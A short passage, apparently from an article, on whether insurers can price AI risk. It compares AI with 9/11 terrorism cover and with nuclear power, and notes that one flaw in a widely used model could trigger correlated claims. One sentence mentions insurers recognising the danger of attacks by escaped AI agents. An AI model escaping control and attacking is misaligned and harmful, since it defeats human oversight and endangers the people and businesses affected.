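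Insurers' record suggests that they can price rare disasters, but only those they have thought about. Trout cites the attacks of September 11, 2001. Insurers had been covering terrorism at no extra charge, and afterwards the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers now at least recognise the danger of attacks by escaped AI agents.

AI may still be harder to insure than nuclear power. An accident at one reactor doesn't usually cause accidents at the others, so an insurance pool can spread the cost over many plants and years. But thousands of businesses may run the same AI model, and a single flaw in it could produce claims from all of them at once.
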